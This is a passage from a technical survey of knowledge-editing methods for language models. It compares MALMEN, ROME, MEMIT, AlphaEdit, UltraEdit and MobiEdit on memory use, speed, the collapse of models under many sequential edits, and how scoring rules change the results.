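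In the earlier example of two interfering edits, adding the separate updates moved each output by only 0.4 instead of 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, MALMEN's formula gives $S = (0.8, -1.6)$, which moves both outputs by 0.8 in the right directions. A smaller $\lambda$ brings the size of each movement closer to 1.

The $\lambda$ term is also necessary because $UU^\top$ has no inverse when there are fewer tokens than key dimensions. When Tan and colleagues removed the term for batches of 512 edits, training on BERT-base stopped with an error, and the edited GPT-2 got nothing right.

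Interference can be measured directly as the relative error between each desired change $d_t$ and the change $Su_t$ that the combined edit actually produced. This error grew with the number of edits under both summing and least squares, but it was about a thousand times smaller under least squares.

### Two separate backward passes

To save memory, MALMEN never runs one backward pass through the language model and the hypernetwork together. Let $A = UU^\top + \lambda I$. One training step then goes as follows:

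1. The program runs the edits through the language model in small batches and stores the pairs $(u_t, \delta_t)$.
2. It runs the pairs through the hypernetwork, again in small batches and without storing intermediate results. It then computes $S$ for each layer and edits the weights.
3. It runs the rephrased and unrelated questions through the edited model, and backpropagates only as far as the edited matrices. The gradients add up to one matrix $G$ per layer, which has the same shape as the weights however many questions there are.
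4. It works out how the loss depends on each $d_t$.
5. It runs the pairs through the hypernetwork a second time, now storing intermediate results for one small batch at a time, and backpropagates from the $d_t$ to the hypernetwork's weights.

The fourth step is what makes the split possible. If $D$ changes by a small amount $\mathrm{d}D$, then $S$ changes by $\mathrm{d}D\,U^\top A^{-1}$, and the loss changes by

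$$\operatorname{tr}\big(G^\top\,\mathrm{d}D\,U^\top A^{-1}\big) = \operatorname{tr}\big((GA^{-1}U)^\top\,\mathrm{d}D\big)$$

The gradient with respect to $d_t$ is therefore

$$g_t = GA^{-1}u_t$$

Once the program has $G$ and $A$, it can calculate $g_t$ for each token separately. In the fifth step, it treats each $g_t$ as a constant and backpropagates the sum of $g_t^\top d_t$. By the chain rule, this gives exactly the same gradient as one long backward pass, but it requires running the hypernetwork a second time.

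For GPT-J, $G$ and $A$ take 1.3 GB per layer in 32-bit regardless of the number of edits, but the stored pairs still accumulate. MALMEN edits one matrix in each of the last six blocks, so the pairs for each token again take 0.49 MB. For GPT-J, the program stores pairs only for the tokens that predict the answer. At three such tokens per fact, 16,384 facts would take 24 GB. The program uses only a small batch of pairs at a time, so it can keep the rest in main memory or on disk.

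Tan and colleagues measured memory use on GPT-2 for 32 to 8,192 edits. MEND's original training method soon exceeded the hardware's memory limit, whereas MALMEN's memory use grew slowly. *EMSEdit* (2025), a later editor that learns to transform several successive gradient steps, saves memory by updating the hypernetwork after every backward pass instead of accumulating gradients across passes.

### How well MALMEN works

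With 8,192 zsRE edits on GPT-J, MALMEN reached 99.7% efficacy and 92.8% generalisation. Storing the pairs for every token instead of only the answer tokens lowered these to 94.0% and 85.5% and raised the time on an A40 from 4.4 to 7.2 hours, but doing so gave better results on BERT-base with 512 edits. Tan and colleagues report that MALMEN could make over a hundred times as many edits to GPT-J as MEND at similar accuracy. It outperformed MEMIT overall, although its specificity was sometimes up to two percentage points below the best method's.

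The mistakes were often a single wrong token. An edited T5 model gave a launch date of 28 September 1973 instead of 28 November, and answered an unrelated question about the setting of *Sex and the City* with "San York City".

For 16,384 GPT-J edits on an A100, MALMEN took 12.25 hours including training, and MEMIT took 33.75. MALMEN may not edit faster, though, because at the speed Meng and colleagues measured, MEMIT would need only about 12.2 hours for that many edits. Tan and colleagues don't break down the 33.75 hours, but the extra time could well have gone to computing the covariance matrices. In that case, computing them from the much smaller text sample that Gupta and colleagues recommend would remove nearly all of MALMEN's lead.

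MALMEN is also designed for one large batch, and its hypernetwork learns to edit the original weights. When Liu and colleagues applied it to 2,000 facts in 20 successive batches, its efficacy on zsRE with GPT-J was only 33.3%, compared with 96.9% for MEMIT. Much of this weakness seems to come from its training. The training scheme in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025), which prepares a hypernetwork for a sequence of edits, raised MALMEN's scores by 51.86% on average and MEND's by 22.89%. However, combining updates by least squares, as MALMEN does, may not help in such sequences. In *HiEdit*, two editors designed for sequences scored 2.29% and 4.99% higher on average when they used MEND's method of combining updates instead.

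### Growth by method

The table shows how time and GPU memory depend on the number of edits $n$, leaving out the model's weights and any preparation that doesn't depend on $n$.

| Method | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Linear | Constant for a fixed batch size |
| ROME, one edit after another | Linear | Constant |
| MEMIT, searches one at a time | Linear | Nearly constant (82 KB per fact for GPT-J, avoidable) |
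| MEMIT, $b$ searches at a time | Linear, at most $b$ times faster | Proportional to $b$ |
| MEND, making edits | Linear | Constant |
| MEND, training on batches of $n$ | Linear per training step | Linear |
| MALMEN, training on batches of $n$ | Linear per training step | Nearly constant if the pairs are stored elsewhere |
| Editors with an outside memory | Linear | Linear and permanent |

*UltraEdit* (2025) introduces an editor that has no external memory. It criticises methods that rely on external memory because these store an entry for each edit, so their memory use grows with the number of edits.

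Memory can grow quite slowly. If an entry consists of two vectors of GPT-J's hidden width, it takes 33 KB in 32-bit, and 10,000 entries take 0.33 GB. The key covariance matrix for a single layer uses as much memory as 32,768 entries would. But MEMIT needs that matrix only while it edits, whereas the entries have to stay available afterward because the model must check every question against them.

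## How many edits can a model take before it degrades?

Sequential edits with the original ROME and MEMIT have ruined models after anywhere from fewer than 100 facts to about 1,400. Newer editors have raised the limit to several thousand or more. The model usually fails before the GPU runs out of memory, because memory use barely grows with each edit, and a GPU that can make one edit can make ten thousand in sequence.

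### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time without restoring the weights between edits. For ROME, they drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject repeated. As the edits accumulated, they checked whether each new edit worked, how many earlier edits the model had forgotten, and how well the model did on four tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark.

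The model degraded in two phases under repeated ROME edits. At first, nearly every new edit worked, but accuracy on neighbouring facts slowly fell, the model lost a growing number of earlier edits, and its GLUE scores dropped slightly. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single update erased most of the earlier edits and made the model fail every task. After that, new edits also failed increasingly often.

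MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. When edited one fact at a time with MEMIT, GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits, and it forgot roughly a third as many facts as it did with ROME. GPT-J's task scores held up well, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before it collapsed. Constrained fine-tuning caused no sudden collapse, but the model remembered only a handful of edits at any time. With MEND, the model forgot earlier edits almost at once.

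In each collapse, the edited weights jumped away from their original values. To test whether accumulated damage or a single fact was responsible, the researchers took each fact that had triggered a ROME collapse and made it the first edit to a fresh model. These edits, which they call disabling edits, still broke the model, and on average they moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. The fact that triggered MEMIT's collapse did no such damage when edited first, so MEMIT's failure depended on the earlier edits.

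### A mismatch in ROME's code

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found nothing in ROME's mathematics that would produce such large updates, so they turned to its code. The published formula uses one key throughout, the average $k$ over random prefixes. In some places, however, the code used the key $k_o$ for the prompt without any prefix:

$$\Delta_{code} = \frac{(v - Wk_o)\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k_o}$$

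Multiplying this by $k_o$ gives $v - Wk_o$, so the new matrix still returns $v$ for the plain prompt and the edit appears to work. But the denominator now combines two different keys and can come close to zero, whereas the denominator in the correct formula, $k^\top C^{-1}k$, is always positive. In the two-dimensional example from the section on ROME, changing the plain key from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -0.2)$ would reduce the denominator from 1.25 to 0.05, making the update 25 times as large for the same residual.

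The repaired version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. A second version, p-ROME, uses the plain key everywhere. Both avoided the sudden collapse. These are the results after 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits to GPT-J, under the looser scoring rule:

| Version | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
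| r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

This fault therefore probably contributed to ROME's failure in the 10,000-edit comparison with MEMIT. But repairing it doesn't stop the slower decline. Specificity is about 83% in unedited GPT-J and 59.5% after r-ROME's 5,000-edit sequence. When r-ROME made each edit separately, the right answer to a neighbouring prompt was on average 26 percentage points more probable than the wrong one. After the 5,000-edit sequence, that margin was 0.16 points. Gupta and colleagues also report that r-ROME's updates kept growing and that task performance still fell eventually.

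### Why models still decline

One cause of degradation is that the edited matrices grow. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The norm of the edited matrices, a measure of their overall size, rose more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so larger matrices give the edited layers more influence over the answer. This helps an edit override what the other layers contribute, but the model's other abilities may depend on those contributions.

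*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives upper limits on this growth. If each update ignores earlier edits, as in ROME and MEMIT, $t$ updates can add up to growth proportional to $t$. Some editors, including AlphaEdit, add the keys of earlier edits to the matrix they invert. That matrix then grows with $t$, so each update shrinks roughly as $1/t$, and the total grows only as

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{t} \approx \ln t + 0.58$$

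For 10,000 edits this sum is about 9.8. The limits describe the worst case and assume the residuals stay bounded, which may not be true once a model is failing.

Overlapping keys do further damage because each edit also shifts the outputs for the keys of earlier edits. If each later edit shifts an old fact's output by 2% of a typical residual, 1,000 edits shift it by about 63% of a typical residual when the shifts point in random directions, but by 20 times a typical residual when they all point the same way.

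The search for a target also tends to overfit, so the edited model assigns too high a probability to the new facts. Unedited Llama 3 assigns an average probability of 49% to facts it has learned, but Gupta and colleagues found that the average for edited facts was 75% with AlphaEdit and 99% with EMMET. They suspect that this overfitting contributes to the loss of general ability.

MEMIT computes its covariance matrices from the unedited model, and MEND trains its hypernetwork on it, so both become outdated as edits accumulate. In the higher layers that MEMIT edits, later edits may also change the key the model produces for a subject, so that it no longer matches the key used in an earlier edit.

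### AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit restricts updates to directions that existing keys hardly use. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from the observation that an update $\Delta$ with $\Delta K_0 = 0$ leaves the outputs for all the keys in $K_0$ unchanged. To construct one, they compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly existing keys use the corresponding direction. They keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and define the projection

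$$P = \hat U\hat U^\top$$

Multiplying an update by $P$ removes every component along the directions in use. AlphaEdit then solves

$$\text{minimise } \|(W + \Delta P)K - V\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term stores the new facts, the second limits the size of the change, and the third protects earlier edits. There is no term for old knowledge because the projection already protects it. With $R$ for the residuals, the change to the weights is

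$$\Delta P = RK^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + KK^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

For example, suppose ordinary keys lie along the first of two axes, so $P$ keeps only the second. Let the old matrix be the identity, the key $(1, 1)$ and the target $(3, 1)$, with no earlier edits. The formula then adds $(0, 1)$ to the matrix's first row. This moves the output halfway to its target, from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$, and the outputs for ordinary keys don't change.

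Fang and colleagues tested 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

| Model | Editor | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 546 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 619 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 | 477 |
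| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 | 598 |

MEND's efficacy on zsRE in the same test was below 1% on all three models. AlphaEdit also kept Llama 3's scores on six general tasks at their original level for 3,000 edits, whereas with the other editors, those scores were approaching zero after 2,000. The projection seems to help on its own. When Fang and colleagues added only that step to MEMIT and two other editors, editing scores rose by 28% on average and general-task scores by 43%.

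### Past 3,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the efficacy, generalisation and specificity scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, efficacy on the same three models was 48% to 49%, no better than chance under the looser rule. At 10,000, it was 48% on GPT-2 XL, 69% on Llama 3 and 98% on GPT-J. The extra 5,000 edits seem unlikely to have restored the ones GPT-J had lost, so one of its two scores may be wrong. Suresh and Hariharan do not resolve this. The 69% for Llama 3 is more secure, because Gupta and colleagues measured a similar 73%.

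Llama 3's general ability declined the most. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on XSTest also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. XSTest measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests and still answers harmless ones that sound unsafe.

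One reason for the decline is that AlphaEdit's protection is only approximate. The model still makes some use of directions with small eigenvalues, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the projection is computed from a finite sample of keys. Each update therefore alters existing knowledge slightly, and the changes accumulate. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) tracked the dominant directions of the edited weights in Llama 3 over 10,000 AlphaEdit edits. By the end, their similarity to the original directions was below 0.3, where 1 means no change, and the fall closely matched the loss of GLUE performance.

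The text used for the sample also affects how much the model degrades. In *Moir*, AlphaEdit with key statistics from Wikipedia reduced Qwen3's scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming) to near zero. With the paper's own statistics, the scores stayed close to their original level. Wikipedia contains relatively little arithmetic or code, so the directions these skills need may appear unused in its statistics. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 were stable with either set of statistics.

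AlphaEdit works poorly on some models from the start. Suresh and Hariharan measured an efficacy of 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B after 2,000 edits but only 45% on Gemma 2 2B. They suspect that Gemma's extra normalisation step after each MLP layer rescales the edit.

### Later remedies

Gupta and colleagues' editor, ENCORE, addresses both overfitting and matrix growth. It stops each search once the new answer is the most probable one after every prompt, and it constrains the norm of the edited matrix. ENCORE made 10,000 sequential edits without lowering the model's scores on six general tasks. Early stopping alone raised AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama 3 from 72.7% to 88.4% and cut the time per edit from 9.4 to 3.4 seconds. But specificity rose only from 52.9% to 56.5%, compared with about 89% in the unedited model, so a model can keep its general abilities and still lose many neighbouring facts.

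*BetaEdit* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on Qwen3. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, its editor had an efficacy of 78.5%, while MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two others were at zero. But its specificity had fallen from 14.0% before editing to 3.8%. Of the older methods, MEMIT lasted longer than AlphaEdit in this test. At 5,000 edits, MEMIT's efficacy was still 85.3%, while AlphaEdit's was already zero.

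*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen et al., 2026) found that several editors that survive long sequences of edits normalise their gradients using statistics that they update as edits arrive. UltraEdit, which works this way, has reached two million edits. Removing the normalisation caused immediate collapse. The paper proves that combining this normalisation with a regularised least-squares step keeps updates bounded in size and makes them nearly perpendicular to one another over time.

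*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* instead makes a sequence of updates equal to one large batch. Let $A$ be the sum of $C_0$ and $kk^\top$ for every edit so far, including the new one. With new and old associations weighted as in MEMIT, the paper's update simplifies to

$$W' = W + (v - Wk)\,k^\top A^{-1}$$

After each step, the matrix is the same as if MEMIT had written all the facts together, provided the keys and targets are the ones the batch would have used. Rounding errors can still make the sequence drift from the batch solution. In the paper's test on Llama 3, sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000.

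Conflicting facts are also a problem for this method, as they are for the batch. If a country changes its prime minister, the program would have to remove the outdated pair before adding the new one.

### MEMOIR's test on Llama 3

In the hardest of these comparisons, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, made up to 15,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, always one at a time. The table shows the average of efficacy, generalisation and specificity after different numbers of edits, on a scale from 0 to 1:

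| Editor | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.03 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRACE | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| WISE | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| MEMOIR | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The last three editors leave the original weights alone. GRACE stores corrections in an external table. At 7,000 edits it answered only 31% of rephrased questions correctly, although its average looks steady. WISE writes edits into a copy of one layer's weights. MEMOIR adds a separate matrix that starts at zero, and each edit changes only 4,096 of its 14,336 columns. It chooses the columns based on the prompt's activations, so edits for different facts overlap less. For each question, it compares the question's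 pattern of columns with those of past edits and switches the extra matrix off if none is similar enough.

MEMIT's score of 0.00 in the test by Wang and colleagues is compatible with its 96.7% efficacy after 10,000 edits to GPT-J, because the edits were applied differently. The 10,000 edits formed a single batch, so the least-squares solution could account for the overlap between all the keys, and each matrix changed only once. Wang and colleagues made 7,000 edits one at a time, changing each matrix 7,000 times, and MEMIT's formula took no account of the earlier changes. AlphaEdit does account for earlier changes, but its good results after 2,000 edits came from only 20 updates.

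Batching can't be the only factor, because MEMIT lasted for about 1,400 single edits on GPT-J but failed before 100 on Llama 3. MEMIT also did much worse on Llama 3 in the batches of 100. Wang and colleagues set MEMIT's $\lambda$ to 15,000, the original value for GPT-J, and ran the older editors through EasyEdit, so the settings or the software may have contributed.

### How scoring changes the verdict

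A ruined model scores close to 0 in MEMOIR's table but about 50% under CounterFact's looser scoring rule. Gupta and colleagues measured 49.7% efficacy for MEMIT after 10,000 sequential edits to Llama 3, which may therefore reflect much the same state as MEMIT's 0.00 in MEMOIR's table.

The scoring rule can also change which editor comes first. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared MEMIT on GPT-J with two methods that put the new facts in the prompt and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. For CounterFact edits in batches of 16, MEMIT came first under the looser rule (0.87) but last when each token of the answer had to be the model's top choice (0.31). Searching the model's text for the answer can also produce false matches. When one model had to name the city where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked,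 the test counted its answer as correct because "Rome" appeared later as a birthplace.

Tests of general ability can miss damage too. Pohl and colleagues wrote up to 2,048 facts in one batch and found little change on most general tasks. Clear differences appeared only on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag, where it picks the most plausible continuation. MEMIT did the least harm on these two, and LoRA the most.

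Good probability scores don't guarantee readable text. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, Suresh and Hariharan's models scored as well as Fang and colleagues had reported but wrote incoherent passages. A fault in the code that generated the text caused part of the incoherence. The passages were still incoherent after they replaced that code, and they could not determine whether the editing itself caused this.

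## Can edits be computed with less memory and less optimisation?

ROME and MEMIT run up to 20 or 25 rounds of gradient descent for each fact, and they also need a key covariance matrix. UltraEdit needs neither and computes an edit from one forward and one backward pass. MobiEdit keeps ROME's search and covariance matrix, but it uses only forward passes instead of backpropagation so that it can run on a phone.

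### UltraEdit: one gradient per fact

*UltraEdit* starts from the same two vectors as MEND, a weight matrix's input $u$ and its output gradient $\delta$. For each batch of facts, usually 100, the program does the following:

1. It runs each fact forward and backward once, and records $u_i$ and $\delta_i$ for every editable matrix at the position where the model should predict the answer.
2. It joins the two into one vector $x_i$, and updates a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for every entry, covering all the facts so far.
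3. It normalises each entry as $(x_i - \mu)/\sigma$, and splits the result into $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde\delta_i$.
4. It sets the change that the edit should make to the matrix's output, with a fixed step size $\eta$:

$$d_i = -\eta\,\|\tilde u_i\|^2\,\tilde\delta_i$$

5. It collects the original inputs $u_i$ as the columns of $U$ and the desired changes as the columns of $D$, and solves one ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the size of the solution) for each matrix:

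$$\text{minimise } \|\Delta U - D\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2, \qquad \Delta = DU^\top(UU^\top + I)^{-1}$$

The running mean needs no record of past facts. After $N$ facts, a new batch of $n$ facts with average $\bar x$ changes it by

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{n}{N+n}\,(\bar x - \mu)$$

If an entry's mean is 2 after 100 facts and the next 100 average 4, the mean moves to 3. If the mean of 2 came from 10,000 facts instead, the same batch would move it only to about 2.02.

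UltraEdit's last step is MALMEN's least squares with $\lambda = 1$. An untrained MALMEN hypernetwork returns its normalised input unchanged, so UltraEdit is close to MALMEN without the training. One difference is the scaling factor, which is $\|\tilde u_i\|^2$ in UltraEdit and $\tilde u_i^\top u_i$ in MALMEN. Using MALMEN's factor lowered UltraEdit's average efficacy on three models from 84.5% to 74.3%. The other difference is that UltraEdit keeps updating its statistics, and its efficacy was 1.1% when they were frozen.

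Because UltraEdit uses the gradient at the answer, it doesn't require the words that name the subject to be marked. However, gradients sometimes concentrate on punctuation or a misleading adjective instead of the subject.

### Does normalisation replace the covariance matrix?

MEMIT's update contains the inverse of $C_0 + KK^\top$, where $C_0$ protects what the layer already stores. *UltraEdit* argues that normalisation turns $C_0$ into roughly the identity matrix, which would leave the $I + UU^\top$ in its own formula. The underlying mathematics is sound. If every key $k$ becomes $C^{-1/2}k$, the covariance of the new keys is

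$$C^{-1/2}\,C\,C^{-1/2} = I$$

This transformation is called whitening.

The published algorithm doesn't whiten the keys, however. Its regression uses the original inputs, and the normalised ones affect only the length of $d_i$. The identity matrix therefore penalises all directions equally. In the two-dimensional example from the section on ROME, ignoring $C$ raised the average disturbance to ordinary outputs from 3.2 to 5. Normalising the inputs in the regression would help only partly, because dividing each entry by its standard deviation doesn't remove the correlations between entries. The statistics also come from the edited questions, not from ordinary text, so they contain little information about what the layer already stores.

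Ma and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation based on the gradients. They split each gradient into a part shared by all edits and a part specific to the fact. If every edit pushed the outputs in the shared direction, the shifts would add up over thousands of edits. Subtracting the running mean removes most of the shared part, and the estimate of that mean improves as facts accumulate. This would explain why, oddly, the second half of a sequence of edits went better in their experiments if the model had already received the first half. Their proof assumes that the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly as editing continues, which they could check only indirectly.

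Their own editor, StableEdit, adds a warm-up on a few extra facts and fully whitens the gradients. On Mistral 7B, it raised efficacy from 76.0% to 78.9% on WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata. The warm-up facts needn't resemble the later edits. Using medical facts instead changed the scores by only 0.43 points on average.

Without normalisation, UltraEdit's edits had no effect. Its average efficacy falls from 84.5% to 36.15%, which is also the average score of the three unedited models. The reason is the step size $\eta$, which UltraEdit sets to one millionth. With normalisation, $\|\tilde u\|^2$ in GPT-J is typically around 16,384 and the length of $\tilde\delta$ around 64, so the desired change has a length of about 1. Without it, the gradients are presumably so small that the same $\eta$ produces almost no change. A fair test would choose a new $\eta$ for the version without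 normalisation, and neither paper reports one. The failure with frozen statistics is better evidence, because there the scores fell far below those of the unedited models.

### How much faster and smaller is it?

*UltraEdit* reports editing more than seven times as fast as the previous best method, with less than a quarter of the GPU memory. Ma and colleagues later timed several editors on Llama 3 8B:

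| Editor | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|
| UltraEdit | 0.07 |
| StableEdit | 0.10 |
| RLEdit | 0.22 |
| MEND | 1.12 |
| MALMEN | 1.44 |
| AlphaEdit | 6.02 |

In these timings, UltraEdit was about three times as fast as RLEdit, the hypernetwork editor from *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, and 86 times as fast as AlphaEdit. At these speeds, two million edits would take UltraEdit 39 hours and AlphaEdit 139 days.

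Much of UltraEdit's memory saving comes from its choice of which weights to edit. In Mistral 7B, it changes only layers 29 and 30 of 32 (numbered from 0), so the backward pass can stop near the top of the network. In Llama 3, it changes the matrices that widen the hidden state instead of the down-projection matrix. These matrices take inputs with 4,096 entries instead of 14,336, so $UU^\top$ takes 67 MB instead of 820 MB.

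The paper also describes UltraEdit as the only method that can edit a 7-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. That is probably true of the available software, but it isn't a fundamental limit of the older methods. Mistral 7B's weights take about 14.5 GB in 16-bit precision. MEMIT's solve and backup would bring the total to roughly 21 GB, according to the formulas in the section on GPU memory, so the edit would just fit.

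### Two million edits

The largest test uses UltraEditBench, a dataset of about two million facts from Wikidata, with questions written by GPT-4o mini. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Number of edits | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| 20,000 | 85.7 | 81.3 | 68.7 |
| 2 million | 83.5 | 79.1 | 78.1 |

Efficacy hardly fell between 20,000 and two million edits, and results on GPT-J, Mistral and Qwen2.5 were similar. The specificity scores, which are meant to measure whether unrelated answers stay the same, are harder to interpret because the edited model got nearly three times as many of those answers right as the original did. It may have learned the style of the dataset's short answers, or some of the "unrelated" questions may have been about facts that other edits had inserted. In either case, a high score here isn't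 evidence that the model kept its old knowledge.

The scoring rule also makes a large difference. The main results use exact match, which compares the model's top prediction with the correct answer. For zsRE, *UltraEdit* also had another language model judge freely written answers:

| Model | Editor | Efficacy, exact match (%) | Efficacy, judged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | UltraEdit | 90.1 | 52.9 |
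| Llama 3 8B | RLEdit | 91.3 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 74.3 | 58.5 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraEdit | 85.3 | 24.5 |
| Mistral 7B | RLEdit | 72.6 | 7.8 |
| Mistral 7B | AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | UltraEdit | 82.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RLEdit | 84.7 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 16.3 | 0.1 |

On Llama 3, AlphaEdit goes from last place to first. UltraEdit still leads on the other two models, but with much lower scores.

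Teacher forcing probably explains the gap, as one of the paper's examples suggests. When asked about Olivier Renard's citizenship, the unedited model appears to answer "Oliviergium". This would happen if the model first predicted "Olivier", the program then supplied the correct "bel", and the model continued with "gium".

The paper states several limits. It doesn't test every other editor at the largest scales or on larger models, for lack of computing power. It uses the judge only on zsRE because of the cost, and it doesn't evaluate models more broadly after runs as long as two million edits. Its tests of general ability stop at 20,000 edits, where Llama 3's scores on four tasks had barely changed. The two-million-edit result therefore shows that the model kept most of the inserted answers, but not that it kept its other abilities.

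### Editors that keep the search

LOKI, the editor by Eskandar and colleagues, also needs no covariance matrix, but it still runs gradient descent for every fact. It relies on the down-projection matrix having more inputs than outputs. In Llama 3, this matrix maps 14,336 inputs to 4,096 outputs, so at least 10,240 directions of key space have no effect on its output. LOKI finds these directions from the matrix itself and confines each edit to them.

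The justification is that training builds the matrix from products of the form $\delta u^\top$. If no training input used some direction, the finished matrix should map it to zero, apart from the effect of its random initial values. But the matrix may also map to zero a direction that ordinary keys do use, and an edit there could activate one of the "dormant pathways" that Makelov and colleagues described in ROME.

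The projection works well, at least for moderate numbers of edits. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, it raised LOKI's locality score from 0.49 to 0.88. LOKI also chooses layers separately for each fact, which raised the average of its three scores to 0.89, from 0.77 with AlphaEdit's fixed early layers. LOKI mostly chose late layers, so a fixed set of late layers might have achieved much of the gain. Without preparation, LOKI saves only 2.6 seconds per edit over AlphaEdit, which takes 20.2 seconds.

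Some new editors use more optimisation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DOW-KE* that methods such as MEMIT solve for each layer separately and never optimise the combined effect of the changes. Their editor backpropagates the final objective through the whole model and adjusts all the edited layers together.

### MobiEdit: gradients from forward passes

*MobiEdit* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts ROME to the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones, which are built to run models rather than train them. It keeps ROME's key, loss and rank-one update, and changes only how it gets the gradient used to search for the value.

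Let $z$ be the trial vector and $\mathcal L(z)$ the loss. MobiEdit picks $N$ random directions $r_i$, moves $z$ a small distance $\varepsilon$ forwards and backwards along each, and compares the losses:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathcal L(z + \varepsilon r_i) - \mathcal L(z - \varepsilon r_i)}{2\varepsilon}\,r_i$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the fraction is the slope of the loss along $r_i$, which equals $g^\top r_i$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Suppose $g = (3, -1)$. Along $(1, 1)$ the slope is 2, which contributes $(2, 2)$. Along $(1, -1)$ the slope is 4, which contributes $(4, -4)$. The average is $(3, -1)$, the true gradient. With randomly chosen directions, the estimate equals $g$ only on average, because $\mathbb E[rr^\top] = I$ and so $\mathbb E[(g^\top r)\,r] = g$.

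The program needs only the final loss from each pass, so it can discard a layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them.

The price is noise. For normally distributed directions in $d$ dimensions, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{d+1}{N}\,\|g\|^2$$

Lu and colleagues edited Qwen2.5 3B, where $z$ has 2,048 entries. An estimate from a single direction is therefore off by about 45 times the length of the gradient, and reducing the error to the gradient's length would take 2,049 directions, or 4,098 forward passes. The search can still progress in small steps because the errors partly cancel, but Lu and colleagues needed about 20 times as many steps as with backpropagation. The approach suits ROME better than fine-tuning because ROME searches for only one vector, and the noise would be far worse with the millions of weights that fine-tuning adjusts.

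Low-precision arithmetic adds to the noise. *QScheduler* (Domingues do Amaral, Demaj and colleagues, 2026) used forward-only training to adapt image classifiers. In simulations with 8-bit weights, one network's accuracy rose from 28.7% with four directions per step to 86.1% with 1,024. In ordinary floating point, it rose from 75.5% to 90.9%. An 8-bit weight can't change by less than one increment of its scale, so the perturbations are larger than ideal. The paper's scheduler starts with eight directions and doubles the number whenever progress stalls. It reached 86.2% without anyone having to choose the number in advance.

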